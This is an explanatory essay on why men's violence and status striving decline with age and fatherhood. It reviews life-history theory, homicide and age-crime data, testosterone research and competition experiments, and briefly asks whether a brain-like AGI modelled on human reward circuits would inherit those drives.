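# Why men's status striving declines with age and fatherhood, and whether a brain-like AGI would inherit the decline

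## What is the life-history shift, and why ask whether an AI would have it?

The life-history shift is a change that many evolutionary biologists see in men's adult lives, in which effort moves from competing for partners and rank to raising children. For example, a single man of 20 might measure himself against other young men and risk a fight rather than let an insult pass. At 30 he is up at night with a baby and rarely thinks about his old rivals. At 50 he has a settled place at work and among his neighbours, and when somebody challenges it he responds with words.

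On this account, those thirty years should change his status striving, meaning the effort he puts into gaining or keeping rank in the eyes of others. Here, "the decline" means the fall in that striving, or in its violent and risky forms, with age and fatherhood. Crime statistics leave little doubt that the violent forms fall. It is much less clear whether the wish for rank itself falls, or what causes the decline. The cause could be an evolved programme, a hormone, a change in brain circuits, or just that a man with a job and a child has more to lose. The question also matters to some people who work on AI safety, because they expect engineers to build machines on the brain's design, perhaps with human social drives included.

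### Mating effort and parenting effort

Life-history theory is the part of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy among growth, survival, mating and parenting over a lifetime. *Do evolutionary life-history trade-offs influence prostate cancer risk?* explains that energy an animal uses for one function is unavailable for others, so selection favours animals that divide their energy in the way that leaves the most offspring. A young mammal puts energy into growth and upkeep, such as its immune system, and delays reproduction.

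An adult must also divide its reproductive effort, which *Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort* (Longman, Surbey and colleagues, 2018) splits into mating effort and parenting effort. Mating effort is what an animal puts into attracting, pursuing and competing for mates. Parenting effort is everything it puts into its offspring, whether by caring for them directly or by providing for them. Both include risk as well as time and energy, since a parent that faces down a predator may burn few calories and still stand a good chance of dying. The two efforts draw on the same limited resources, and Longman and colleagues note that the balance can differ between species, between individuals, and within one individual as age and conditions change. The life-history shift is a proposed change of this last kind.

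Mating effort and parenting effort overlap, though. *Earlier sexual debut predicts higher (not lower) levels of father care*, a study that followed fathers for 12 weeks, found that men who had first had sex younger spent more time with their children. A simple trade-off between mating and parenting would suggest the reverse. One explanation is that care is partly mating effort, because women often prefer men who invest in children, so a devoted father is more likely to keep his partner and have another child with her.

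### Why males compete, and why early

The biologist Robert Trivers gave the standard explanation of male rivalry in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (1972). He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving but reduces the parent's ability to invest in others. Fighting rivals and searching for mates do not count. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so the two sexes must produce the same total number of young. If one sex invests more in each offspring, its members become the scarce resource, and members of the other sex compete for them because they can gain by breeding with several in succession. In most species males contribute nothing beyond sperm, so the competitors are usually male.

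Trivers relied on an experiment that A. J. Bateman published in 1948. Bateman repeatedly put five male and five virgin female fruit flies together, using genetic markers to match the offspring to their parents. Only 4 per cent of females left no surviving offspring, compared with 21 per cent of males, and the most successful males produced nearly three times as many young as the most successful female. A male's number of offspring rose almost in a straight line with his number of matings, while a female gained little after her first. Biologists call the slope of that line the Bateman gradient. *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography* explains that a steeper gradient in males implies that sexual selection typically acts more strongly on them.

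Snyder and Gowaty (2007) reanalysed the fly experiment, found reasons for concern, and called for others to repeat it with modern statistics and genetics. Brown (2009) mentions reports of greater male variance in some insects and frogs, but calls this only apparent support. Species in which the roles are reversed provide better evidence, because they let us separate the effect of investment from the effect of being male. Male phalaropes (small wading birds) brood the eggs and tend the chicks alone, while the females are larger, brighter and more aggressive, and fight over mates. Pipefish and seahorses show a similar pattern. However, Trivers admitted that nobody had measured how much male and female phalaropes each invested.

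Men are somewhere in the middle. Archer and Carré, in *Testosterone and Aggression*, interpret the evidence on human reproductive success as a sign of mild polygyny (some men have children with several women), combined with a good deal of fatherly care that varies from place to place. Under Trivers's argument, a male who invests less than his mate but more than half as much may do better by staying with one brood than by splitting his investment between two. Social role theory instead traces sex differences in aggression largely to the roles that societies give men and women. Archer (2009) judged sexual selection the more complete explanation of how those differences arose, partly because social role theory includes evolved differences only in physique.

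An example with invented numbers shows why the risk-taking should come early. Suppose an unattached man of 20 can expect one surviving child if he avoids contests for rank. If he enters one, he has a 30 per cent chance of winning and having four children, a 60 per cent chance of losing and still expecting one, and a 10 per cent chance of dying. His expectation is 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 children, so selection favours competing. At 30 he has a partner and two small children, and can expect two more if he avoids contests. The odds are the same, but winning would now add only half a child, and if he died, one of his existing children would on average die too. His expectation from competing is now 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.85, which is less than the two he can expect if he stays out.

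The same reasoning can favor caution in young men, because a man of 20 has most of his reproductive life ahead of him and so has more to lose by dying than a man of 50. In the example, fighting no longer raises his expected number of children once he can expect three without it. The argument for youthful recklessness therefore depends on variance in men's reproductive success. It works where men who don't compete tend to have few children, and where rank won early keeps benefiting a man for years.

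### Dominance and prestige

Dominance is rank that a person gains by force, threat or control over others, while prestige is rank that others grant freely, out of respect for skill, knowledge or generosity. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, drew this distinction and proposed an explanation for why prestige exists. On their account, people learn much of what they know from others, so they benefit from finding the best hunter or boatbuilder and copying him. He has little reason to put up with these learners unless they offer something in return, so they grant him prestige by deferring to him.

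Many social animals have dominance, but Henrich and Gil-White argued that only humans have prestige. The evidence that these are two separate routes to status is fairly good. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* reviews work in North America and in small-scale societies elsewhere. It reports that dominance and prestige were distinct in every study that measured both and accounted for their overlap, though it also cites dissenters. The evidence linking prestige to skill is weaker. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both kinds of ranking, but neither matched what people knew about the task, which is a problem for a theory that starts from learning.

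If a man of 50 no longer threatens anyone but people now seek his advice, he has moved from one route to the other, and his striving may have changed in form more than in strength.

### The challenge hypothesis

If effort does shift from mating to parenting, the leading candidate for the bodily mechanism is testosterone. According to the challenge hypothesis, which came from research on birds, testosterone rises when males compete for mates or rank and falls when they care for young.

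John Wingfield, who studies hormones in wild birds, started from a puzzle he recalled in *Hormones gone wild*, a 2026 interview on the Big Biology podcast. In spring, testosterone surged in some males and hardly rose in others, although all of them held territories, had mates and fed young. His group began playing recorded song to male song sparrows to imitate a rival. *A continuing saga* (Wingfield, 2005) reports that the resident's testosterone rose within 10 to 30 minutes of such a staged intrusion. When the researchers gave males testosterone implants, the birds tended to do less for their chicks. *The "Challenge Hypothesis"* (Wingfield, Hegner and colleagues, 1990) used records from more than 20 species of free-living birds to examine how testosterone patterns differed among monogamous, polygynous and polyandrous species (in the last, one female has several males).

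High testosterone goes with weaker immune defences and riskier behaviour, as Archer and Carré explain, so a male benefits from keeping it high only where competition is constant and winning decides who breeds. Where chicks need their father, he does better with a moderate level that rises briefly when a rival appears. *Sex differences in testosterone and hematocrit levels reflect mating system differences* compares two Arctic shorebirds, and its results fit the predicted difference in typical levels. Male pectoral sandpipers, which are polygynous and leave all the care to females, had more testosterone than male red phalaropes, which provide all the care themselves.

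In sparrows, at least, the extra testosterone seems to prolong a quarrel more than start one. In autumn, when Wingfield could detect no testosterone in his sparrows, the males still responded to an intruder much as they did in spring, and so did castrated males. But they stopped singing and patrolling within minutes of the intruder's removal, whereas spring males kept going for a day. Testosterone implants restored the persistence. However, black redstarts show no rise in testosterone when a rival intrudes, and some sparrows make the relevant steroids inside the brain, so a blood sample shows no change.

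The psychologist John Archer extended the challenge hypothesis to humans in his review *Testosterone and human aggression* (2006). He predicted that testosterone would rise to moderate levels at puberty, rise further with sexual arousal and with challenges among young men, and fall when men had offspring to care for. He also predicted that testosterone would differ between men who put more effort into mating and men who put more into parenting. The studies he reviewed supported most of these predictions, although few had been designed to test them. Archer and Carré note that the hypothesis is generally supported across vertebrates, but its specific link to monogamous species in which both parents care for the young does not always hold. *Human Reproductive Behavior, Life History, and the Challenge Hypothesis* (Gray, Straftis and colleagues, 2019) extends the hypothesis to the whole life course,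 including the years when men's testosterone and mating effort both decline.

The brain controls testosterone through a series of hormones. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that makes the pituitary gland below it release others, which stimulate the testes to produce testosterone. Testosterone in the blood acts on the hypothalamus and pituitary to reduce this hormone release, while other signals in the brain, such as those triggered by a rival, can increase it.

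### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like AGI is an AGI whose learning and motivation would run on the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain's. Nobody has built one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has written more about the idea than most, calls such systems "hypothetical" in the first line of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*

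Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and learns nearly everything it holds within a lifetime. The steering subsystem is the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose mostly innate circuits supply drives and rewards. An essay in the magazine Asterisk compares the two to a learner and a teacher. Squirrels and humans have much the same learning machinery, but different innate rewards lead squirrels to bury nuts and humans to develop language and elaborate social skills. Engineers call the rule that sets such rewards a reward function. It determines which situations count as good or bad for a learning agent, and so shapes what the agent comes to want.

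In a machine, that rule would be code. Byrnes's announcement, *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!*, describes a reward function "slot" that programmers could fill with whatever they liked, including something like human social instincts if they understood those instincts well enough.

Byrnes's theory of the brain may be wrong, and the first AGI may not be brain-like. Byrnes thinks evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject his claim that the cortex starts out blank, and the Asterisk essay, though friendly, describes the theory as far from validated in its details. Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this approach will not reach general intelligence. He guesses that a superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but allows that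 it could be sooner or later. If language models reach general intelligence first, his model of the brain has much less to offer AI safety.

The hypothalamus starts the chain of signals that leads to testosterone production in men, and in Byrnes's model it also helps supply the rewards that make people care about rank. This does not mean that the same mechanism both creates the desire for rank and reduces it. The desire might come from one rule, while its decline in fathers might come from a second rule, a hormone, or years of experience. Byrnes sees no difficulty in programming virtual hormones into a machine, but the programmers would have to know which ones to include. It is therefore unclear whether people who copied human social drives into a machine would also copy what quiets those drives.

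## How large is the young-male peak in violence and risk-taking?

Men in their late teens and twenties kill far more often than older men or than women of any age. In Australia between mid-2008 and mid-2010, police registered 5.8 male homicide offenders a year per 100,000 men aged 18 to 24, compared with 3.2 for men aged 35 to 49 and 0.4 for men aged 65 and over. *The Young Male Syndrome Revisited* (Farsang and Kocsor, 2016) compares these rates with Hungarian ones for 2011 to 2013, which fell from 6.4 at ages 18 to 24 to 0.8 over 60. In both countries, the rate for young men was at least eight times the rate for old men. Researchers agree much less about whether the peak always comes at the same age and about what causes it.

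### Detroit in 1972

The psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly gave this pattern its usual name, the young male syndrome, and an evolutionary explanation. In *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, Wilson and Daly (1985) argued from sexual selection that willingness to join dangerous contests should be greatest in the age and sex that faced the most intense reproductive competition during human evolution, which on Trivers's reasoning means young men. It should also be greater in people whose current circumstances suggest they will fail to reproduce.

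They tested this on homicides in Detroit in 1972. Klebba reported in *Mortality Trends for Homicide* that 19,638 people died by homicide nationally that year, and that the male death rate was 4.2 times the female rate. Killers and victims in Detroit were similar, with young, single, unemployed men heavily overrepresented in both groups.

*A Lifespan Perspective on Homicidal Violence* (Wilson and Daly, 1993) reports that employed and unemployed teenagers in Detroit killed at similar rates, but at every later age the unemployed killed much more often. Similarly, the gap between married and single men was wide only after 25, though age differences remained large within both groups.

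Some of the killings happened during robberies, but more grew out of quarrels in which a man would lose face by backing down. Wilson and Daly judged that many homicides, perhaps most, were status contests of this kind. They cited Marvin Wolfgang's study of Philadelphia, which attributed 37 per cent of homicides to an "altercation of relatively trivial origin; insult, curse, jostling, etc." Such a label describes how a quarrel started but not what either man wanted, so "status competition" is an interpretation of the police file.

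Linking status to reproduction requires a further inference. Wilson and Daly treat a killing as the rare bad outcome of a common kind of contest, in which men who stood their ground usually kept their reputation and, over human evolution, their chances with women. Their argument therefore doesn't require killers to end up with more children. *Substantial but Misunderstood Human Sexual Dimorphism Results Mainly From Sexual Selection* lists several studies in which more aggressive or physically dominant men had greater mating or reproductive success, which gives the inference some support. But the Detroit facts would look much the same if unemployed young men killed simply because they were poor, idle and often in bad company.

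Data from a single American city are also weak evidence for a claim about human nature. Wilson and Daly later compared men who had killed unrelated men in Canada, Chicago, and England and Wales. At its peak, Chicago's rate was more than 30 times that of England and Wales, yet the killers' median ages were 26 in Canada, 24 in Chicago and 25 in England and Wales. The causes of such large differences in violence seem to have little effect on the killers' ages.

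### Homicide by age and sex today

The best recent American figures are for victims. Fowler, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, compiled death certificates, coroners' records and police reports for 2023 from all 50 states and the District of Columbia, with partial coverage of California, Florida and Texas. The table gives their rates per 100,000 people and the ratio of the male rate to the female rate.

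| Age | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 19.9 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 20–24 | 23.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 25–29 | 20.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 30–34 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 35–44 | 15.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 45–54 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 55–64 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 65–74 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Across all ages, the male rate was four times the female rate, almost exactly as in 1972. The male peak changes little between ages 20 and 34, but its height can shift quickly. The rate for men aged 20 to 24 was 30.6 in the 2021 edition of *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, so it fell by nearly a quarter in two years.

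An argument or conflict preceded 41 per cent of the killings of men and boys in which investigators knew the circumstances, and another crime, such as a robbery, preceded 24 per cent. The first figure is close to Wolfgang's for Philadelphia, although the categories differ.

Victims' ages are an imperfect guide to killers' ages, however. The two groups had similar ages in Detroit, but Farsang and Kocsor found that they did not in Hungary or Australia. In Hungary, 45 per cent of male offenders but 76 per cent of male victims were 35 or older, and the risk of being a victim kept rising into old age. In Australia, 60 per cent of male offenders were under 35, compared with 45 per cent of male victims. Fights between young men cannot explain the deaths of so many older men, which counts against the view that homicide is mostly a contest between young equals, at least in those two countries. It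 is weaker evidence against Wilson and Daly's later work, which covered only killings between unrelated men, because the Hungarian and Australian totals include men killed by relatives and partners.

### Does the peak move?

The age-crime curve, which plots offending rates by age, typically rises steeply in adolescence and falls through adulthood. In 1983 Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson claimed that its shape was the same in all social and cultural conditions, and that no variable known to criminology could explain it. Darrell Steffensmeier and colleagues objected in 1989 that robbery peaked a little later than burglary, and white-collar crime much later. Wilson and Daly thought Steffensmeier's group had conceded the main point, since each of those curves still had a single peak.

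Recent arrest figures are a more serious challenge. Tuttle's *The End of the Age-Crime Curve* (2024) compares American male arrest rates from 1985 to 2019 and finds that the peak age for the overall rate rose from around 18 to 27 by 2019. *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* (2025) puts the peak age for all arrests at 32 in 2024.

The peak can appear to move later when younger generations offend less, even if men still calm down at the same age. Suppose police arrest 10 in every 100 men born in 1985 at age 18, and 5 in every 100 at 34. Men born in 2001 offend less, so police arrest 4 in 100 at 18 and will arrest 2 in 100 at 34. The arrest rate halves with age in both groups. But a researcher who compares 18-year-olds with 34-year-olds in 2019 finds 4 arrests per 100 among the teenagers and 5 per 100 among the older men, and could easily conclude that offending peaks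 in men's thirties.

Something like this seems to have happened. When Tuttle followed men born in the same years, the older pattern reappeared. The national curve had shifted because offending by males aged 15 to 19 had suddenly dropped. Butts and Moreno (2025), in *Minor Role IV*, calculate that arrests for violent crime fell 67 per cent among under-18s between 1995 and 2024, 58 per cent among people aged 18 to 24, and only 21 per cent among those aged 25 and over. Comparing age groups at a single time can also exaggerate how much men settle down, as it would have during a decade described by O'Brien, Stockard and Isaacson (1999) in *The Enduring Effects of Cohort Characteristics on Age-Specific Homicide Rates, 1960–1995*. Young Americans became two to three times more likely to commit homicide than in the previous two decades, while those over 25 became less likely to.

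Studies disagree about how far, if at all, the American peak has moved. *Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves* (2025) finds that the peak stayed in the late teens up to 2019, and that only the curves for minor offences became more symmetrical. The disagreement may come from method, since Tuttle's headline figure pools all offences, while this study followed several separately. Arrests also depend on what the police choose to pursue. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025), the arrest rate for drug offences halved between 2019 and 2024.

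Murder is less open to such doubts, and its young peak has held up better. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Homicide Age-Crime Curve* (2026) finds that American arrest rates for murder still peaked in the teens in 2024. Arrests for robbery and rape also peaked near their earlier peak ages. Yet the peak age of accused killers in 2022 to 2024 was 19 among Black Americans, 18 among Hispanic Americans and 31 among non-Hispanic White Americans. Differences in the share of killings that involve partners or relatives could explain part of that gap. But a fixed biological timetable shared by all men would not by itself put one group's peak more than a decade after another's.

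The peak in aggravated assault has moved to older ages, although we would expect assault to follow the same age curve as murder, since whether a fight ends in death or injury depends a good deal on luck. The evidence that differences between birth cohorts explain the shift is ambiguous.

The early peak in offending is less typical outside the United States than American textbooks suggest. *International and Historical Variation in the Age-Crime Curve* (2025), a review from Steffensmeier's group, reports that in most of the other countries it examined, offending peaks after adolescence and spreads over a wider range of ages. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Hirschi and Gottfredson's. Serious violence by men tends to peak between the late teens and the early thirties and then declines, but the peak's height and exact age vary a great deal.

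### Risk outside crime

If young men have a general taste for danger, it should also appear outside robbery and violence. Driving is a good test if the comparison accounts for men driving more than women. Wilson and Daly divided driver deaths in the United States in 1970 by the miles that each age and sex had driven. Young men still died at much higher rates, and the gap between the sexes was widest in the late teens and early twenties.

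Wilson and Daly attributed the gap more to speeding, tailgating, running amber lights and refusing to give way than to poor skill. But other studies they cite found that young male drivers also underestimated the dangers of the road and overrated their own ability. Only a man who sees a risk and takes it anyway has a taste for danger in the strict sense, and death rates can't separate him from a man who doesn't see the risk.

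Total mortality shows a similar pattern to driving. *Understanding Sex Differences in Human Mortality Rates through Tinbergen's Four Questions* (Kruger and Fitzgerald, 2011) reports that in developed countries the gap between male and female death rates is greatest when males mature sexually and begin competing for mates. It also reports that the gap tends to be larger in mammal species with a greater size difference between the sexes, a sign of stronger competition among males. But men also die at higher rates from most diseases, so the gap in total mortality reflects greater physical vulnerability as well as riskier behavior.

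Male suicide does not peak in youth. In the 2023 figures that Fowler and colleagues compiled, the male suicide rate stayed between 26 and 30 per 100,000 from age 20 to 74, and reached 53 among men 85 and over. Excess male mortality is therefore a poor measure of youthful risk-taking unless researchers separate the deaths by cause.

*Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) analysed a survey question about how much adventure and risk mattered to people, answered by about 147,000 people in 77 countries. Appetite for risk declined with age in the great majority of countries. In countries with more hardship, such as high infant mortality, people reported a greater appetite for risk overall, and it declined less with age. Mata and colleagues took this as support for life-history theory, arguing that people with insecure lives have less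 reason to become cautious. It would fit equally well with the simpler idea that older people in poor countries have to take risks.

Newer studies follow the same people for years, which avoids some of the cohort problem. In *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (2017), Dohmen, Falk and colleagues used Dutch and German panels and found that willingness to take risks fell in roughly a straight line from early adulthood to about 65, then more slowly. Violence drops much faster in a man's thirties and forties. Either a small loss of appetite for risk produces a large fall in dangerous fights, or something other than appetite explains much of the decline.

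### Three explanations of the peak

Wilson and Daly favoured competition for mates as the explanation. Kanazawa and Still, in *Why Men Commit Crimes (and Why They Desist)*, extended it from homicide to assault, rape and theft. They argue that this competition selected for men who felt driven to defend their reputation and acquire resources, and that the drive persists even where modern police and prisons make it self-defeating. The theory predicts that violence peaks when men begin competing for partners, that men are far more violent than women, and that men with poor prospects are the most violent. The employment figures from Detroit match the last prediction.

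Kanazawa and Still relied heavily on Hirschi and Gottfredson, though. They reasoned that if the curve is the same in every society, its cause must be something universal, such as an evolved psychology. The newer international evidence shows that the curve is not the same in every society. Wilson and Daly's version is safer, because they expected men's willingness to fight to depend on their circumstances as well as their age. But that makes it hard to tell apart from a purely social explanation, since both predict that an unemployed man of 28 will fight more than his employed neighbour.

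Developmental psychologists instead explain the peak by how the brain matures. In their dual systems model, attraction to novelty and reward strengthens after puberty while self-control matures slowly, so for several years desire is stronger than restraint. *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking and immature self-regulation* (Steinberg et al., 2018) tested this on more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, using questionnaires and laboratory tasks. Sensation seeking peaked at 19, while self-regulation improved until it levelled off between 23 and 26.

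If immature self-control explains the peak, risk-taking of every kind should peak in the late teens, in both sexes and in every country. That timing fits American murder arrests and road deaths well, but it fits a peak at 31 poorly. Immature self-control also explains little of the long decline after 30, because self-control has been mature for years by then, and it doesn't explain why young men are so much more likely than young women to kill.

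A third explanation is social position. Teenagers and young adults often have a lot of freedom, few responsibilities and few legitimate ways to gain money or status, while older people have jobs and reputations to protect. Steffensmeier's group adds that societies differ in what they expect of each age, how closely they supervise the young, and what opportunities for crime they offer. The curve should therefore vary with those conditions.

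The recent fall in youth crime is the strongest evidence for this view. *The International Youth Crime Drop* (Oberwittler and Svensson, 2025) reports that police-recorded youth crime fell by 50 to 75 per cent in many Western countries, sometimes within a few years. Changes in recording cannot explain all of it, since young people's own reports of offending also fell by 35 to 40 per cent in the United States and Sweden between the 1990s and 2015. Genes do not change that fast, and nobody has suggested that adolescent brains began maturing earlier. In surveys from the United States, Sweden and Finland, the best predictors of the fall were less teenage drinking and less unsupervised time with friends.

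Social explanations have a weakness too, because they can be made to fit almost anything. Wilson and Daly pointed out that one criminologist used labelling theory (the idea that treating people as criminals makes them behave as criminals) to explain why crime falls with age, while another deduced from the same theory that crime should keep rising. The evidence on hardship is also mixed. *Economic Change and Homicide in Detroit, 1926-1979* found that poverty was the strongest influence on the city's homicide rate, but that unemployment had only a small effect, and only on killings connected with other crimes. An unemployed man in Detroit was more likely to kill than an employed man of the same age, but the city's homicides did not rise much when more men lost their jobs. Men who were already violent may have found it harder to keep work.

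These explanations are partly compatible. Young men may be readier than others to turn an insult into a fight, but still need an occasion, such as a street corner, a few drinks and an audience. If so, a society that removes those occasions will have far less violence even if the men are just as ready to fight. This would explain how the peak can shrink by half in a generation while young men remain the most likely to kill. It is still a guess, because none of these studies measured readiness and occasion separately in the same men.

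### What women's curves add

Data on women can test the idea that male competition causes the age pattern, because competition among men should not make women's offending rise and fall at the same ages as men's. Kanazawa and Still stated that their theory does not explain women's crime at all. Steffensmeier, Lu and Schwartz, in *Gender variation in the age-crime relation in cross-national context*, compared arrests in Taiwan and the United States. Within each country, the age curves for men and women had very similar shapes, but in Taiwan both sexes' offending was spread more evenly across ages and peaked later. Social position can explain both findings, whereas brain maturation could explain why the sexes match within a country but not why both peak later in Taiwan.

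An evolutionary psychologist could reply that young women also compete for partners, but less dangerously. Kruger and Fitzgerald cite Anne Campbell's argument that women avoid physical danger because a mother's death threatens her children more than a father's does. This plausibly explains women's lower rates, but not why the curve differs between two countries.

Homicide does not follow the pattern for crime in general. In Hungary, 61 per cent of female homicide offenders were 35 or older, compared with 45 per cent of male offenders. In Australia the figures were 57 and 40 per cent. The samples of women are small (80 and 68), but these percentages suggest that killing is more concentrated in youth among men than among women. Women's risk of being killed also changes less with age. *A population-based study of homicide deaths in Ontario, Canada* found that the rate for women was almost the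 same at 15 to 29 as at 30 to 44, while the rate for men fell by about half. This is weak evidence about rivalry between women, however, because current or former partners commit a large share of the killings of women.

The gap between the sexes also depends on the offence. Women's share of adult arrests in the United States rose from 14 per cent in 1980 to 27 per cent in 2024, mainly because arrests of men fell faster. By contrast, men commit about 95 per cent of killings in which killer and victim are of the same sex, and that share is fairly stable across periods and kinds of society. Sexual selection is therefore a more plausible explanation for why men kill each other so much more than women do than for the age at which men stop.

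## Do men want status less as they age?

Men probably want status a little less as they age, but the change is small compared with the fall in violence. In a survey of 62 countries, 70-year-old men were only about 15 percentage points less likely than 20-year-old men to say they were willing to compete against others. Most experiments in which people can compete for money have found no decline, and one found a rise until about age 50.

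A man may stop fighting because he cares less about rank, because he has found safer ways to gain it, or because he already has as much as he wants. Few studies can distinguish these explanations, so it matters exactly what each one measured.

### What people say they want

Much of the survey evidence comes from a questionnaire called the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) lists the seven motives it measures: self-protection, avoiding disease, belonging to groups, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for kin. The status questions ask whether people care if others respect their rank, and whether they try to avoid losing status. The mate-seeking questions ask, for example, how much time people spend thinking about ways to meet possible partners.

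People with partners report much less mate seeking than single people. In *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues pooled answers from 12,046 people and found that those outside committed relationships scored 1.21 standard deviations higher than those in them. This means the average single person scores above almost nine in ten people with partners. A correction to *Family Matters* later reissued the chart of these results, so the exact figure needs some caution. Mate seeking also rose steadily between ages 18 and 30, so the wish for a partner was still growing at ages when many kinds of offending have begun to fall.

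Even young people rated caring for family above mate seeking. American students with an average age of 19 scored 1.52 standard deviations higher on caring for family than on mate seeking, and Ko and colleagues found the same order in each of 27 countries. *Family still matters* (Pick, 2022) found that this order held through the pandemic. Men therefore already care about family when they are young. But the inventory can't show how much fatherhood adds, because only parents answer the questions about children.

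The desire for status seems to be partly independent of mate seeking. In the countries that Pick and colleagues surveyed before the pandemic, people typically scored higher on status than on mate seeking. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 4.4 and 3.3 in Australia, for example, and 5.1 and 3.8 in China. If people wanted status only to find a partner, we might expect them to want it less once they had one. An evolutionary psychologist could reply that a motive can serve an end without the person knowing it, and Ko and colleagues say that men might not connect their desire for status with finding mates. We can learn little about ageing from these samples, since their average ages were 24 and 29.

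Neel, Kenrick and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Differences in Fundamental Social Motives*, directly tested whether age, sex and other features of people's lives predicted each motive. Moshkforoush, in *Correlations of Fundamental Social Motives with Personality Measures and Life History Variables*, repeated the work and counted a correlation as replicated if it fell within 0.15 of the original. The correlations between people's life circumstances and their status and mate-seeking scores replicated most often, with only one failure for each of the two motives. But the replication had 34 participants, and in a sample that small, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by more than 0.15, so the agreement is very weak evidence for the original findings.

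Other surveys give some support to the idea that the drive weakens with age. In research described in Neuroscience News' *15 Key Motives Drive Human Behavior*, younger people put more weight on status and play, while older people put more on comfort and fear. But this is evidence about priorities, and a motive can rank lower because another has become more pressing. A man with a bad heart may think more about his health without caring any less about his reputation. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, a literature review, concludes that status matters to people of all ages, though it could still matter somewhat less to older people.

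*Suppress to get along*, a psychology paper on motives at work, hypothesizes that status striving declines with age because younger workers want to grow and advance, while older workers prefer to keep what they have achieved and pass on their skills. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as striving. A senior surgeon may want no promotion but still work to guard his position against younger rivals, and one of the inventory's status questions would pick up that effort.

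### Choosing to compete

Economists measure willingness to compete by letting people choose how an experimenter pays them. A participant can take a fixed sum for each correct answer, or enter a contest that pays more to the winner and nothing to the loser. This method doesn't rely on what people say about themselves.

The best-known result on age comes from Ulrich Mayr and colleagues at the University of Oregon. High-school students recruited adults at a shopping mall in Eugene to check simple sums, such as whether 7 + 2 + 3 − 6 equals 5. *The taste for competition peaks at age 50* (Jarrett, 2011) describes how participants worked in private booths for 30 seconds at a time. They first earned points for each answer, then only for beating a randomly chosen rival, and then chose between the two schemes for a final round. They didn't learn how they had done until the end.

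Mayr's team found that nearly 70 per cent of men aged 45 to 54 chose to compete, compared with just over 50 per cent of men aged 25 to 34. The team had expected competitiveness to fall with age, partly because testosterone does. Older participants were as good at the sums as younger ones, and differences in confidence did not explain the rise in competitiveness.

This result is less solid than its fame suggests. According to the University of Oregon's *Researchers find risk-taking behavior rises until age 50* (2011), the analysis covered 281 men spread fairly evenly over five age groups. Each group therefore had about 56 men, and the gap between the two groups amounts to roughly ten people. The analysis also left out everyone under 25, and male violence is often highest before that age. Finally, the men of 50 grew up in a different period from the men of 30. Mayr's team saw no reason why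 this would have made the older men more competitive, but they couldn't rule it out.

Other experiments have not reproduced the peak. *Aging and wisdom*, a review of economic and social decisions in old age, found three experiments on competition, including Mayr's. The other two, by Charness and Villeval and by Sproten and Schwieren, detected no significant age difference in willingness to compete. None of the three found that older people competed less well. On this evidence, men remain willing to enter this kind of contest as they age, but the claim that their willingness peaks at 50 comes from a single sample.

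By contrast, the largest study, *A competitive world* (Buser, Cappelen and colleagues, 2026), found that older people were less willing to compete. It used a 2022 poll that asked 66,072 adults whether they were generally willing to compete against others. Among people in the same country with similar education and income, agreement fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each year of age. The decline was roughly linear and appeared in all but five countries. Because the question is so general, the researchers checked it against behaviour in a separate American sample of about 1,000 people. In that sample, 64 per cent of those who strongly agreed entered a contest for money, compared with 24 per cent of those who strongly disagreed.

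The details don't fit the life-history account very well. Women's willingness fell at about the same rate as men's, so the gap between the sexes stayed roughly constant. If a cause specific to men, such as falling testosterone, explained the men's decline, a separate cause would have to happen to produce the same rate of decline in women. Marriage doesn't seem to explain the decline either. The age difference was about 0.2 points a year after Buser and colleagues controlled for confidence and willingness to take risks, and it stayed there when they also controlled for marriage, religion and place of residence. They did not separate fathers from childless men.

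Part of the decline may be a difference between generations. Buser and colleagues found that people who grew up amid greater inequality or faster population growth were more willing to compete as adults. In a country where inequality has risen, younger people would be more competitive because of their upbringing, which would exaggerate the decline with age. Slowing population growth would have the opposite effect and hide some of the decline.

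Older people also attached slightly more importance to children being willing to compete, even though they were less willing to compete themselves. This might be because people shift their effort from their own contests to those of the next generation, or simply because older people have stricter ideas about how to raise children.

A comparison of fathers with childless men could mistake a difference that existed before fatherhood for an effect of fatherhood. *Gender differences in willingness to compete* (Buser, 2026) reviews work by Dariel and Nikiforakis, who found that mothers in the United Arab Emirates and the United States were less willing to compete than women without children. Using Dutch data that followed the same people over time, they attributed the difference to which women became mothers rather than to having a child. Buser also cites experiments in which women competed more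 readily when the winnings went to their children. If men respond similarly, fatherhood could give them new reasons to compete while removing old ones.

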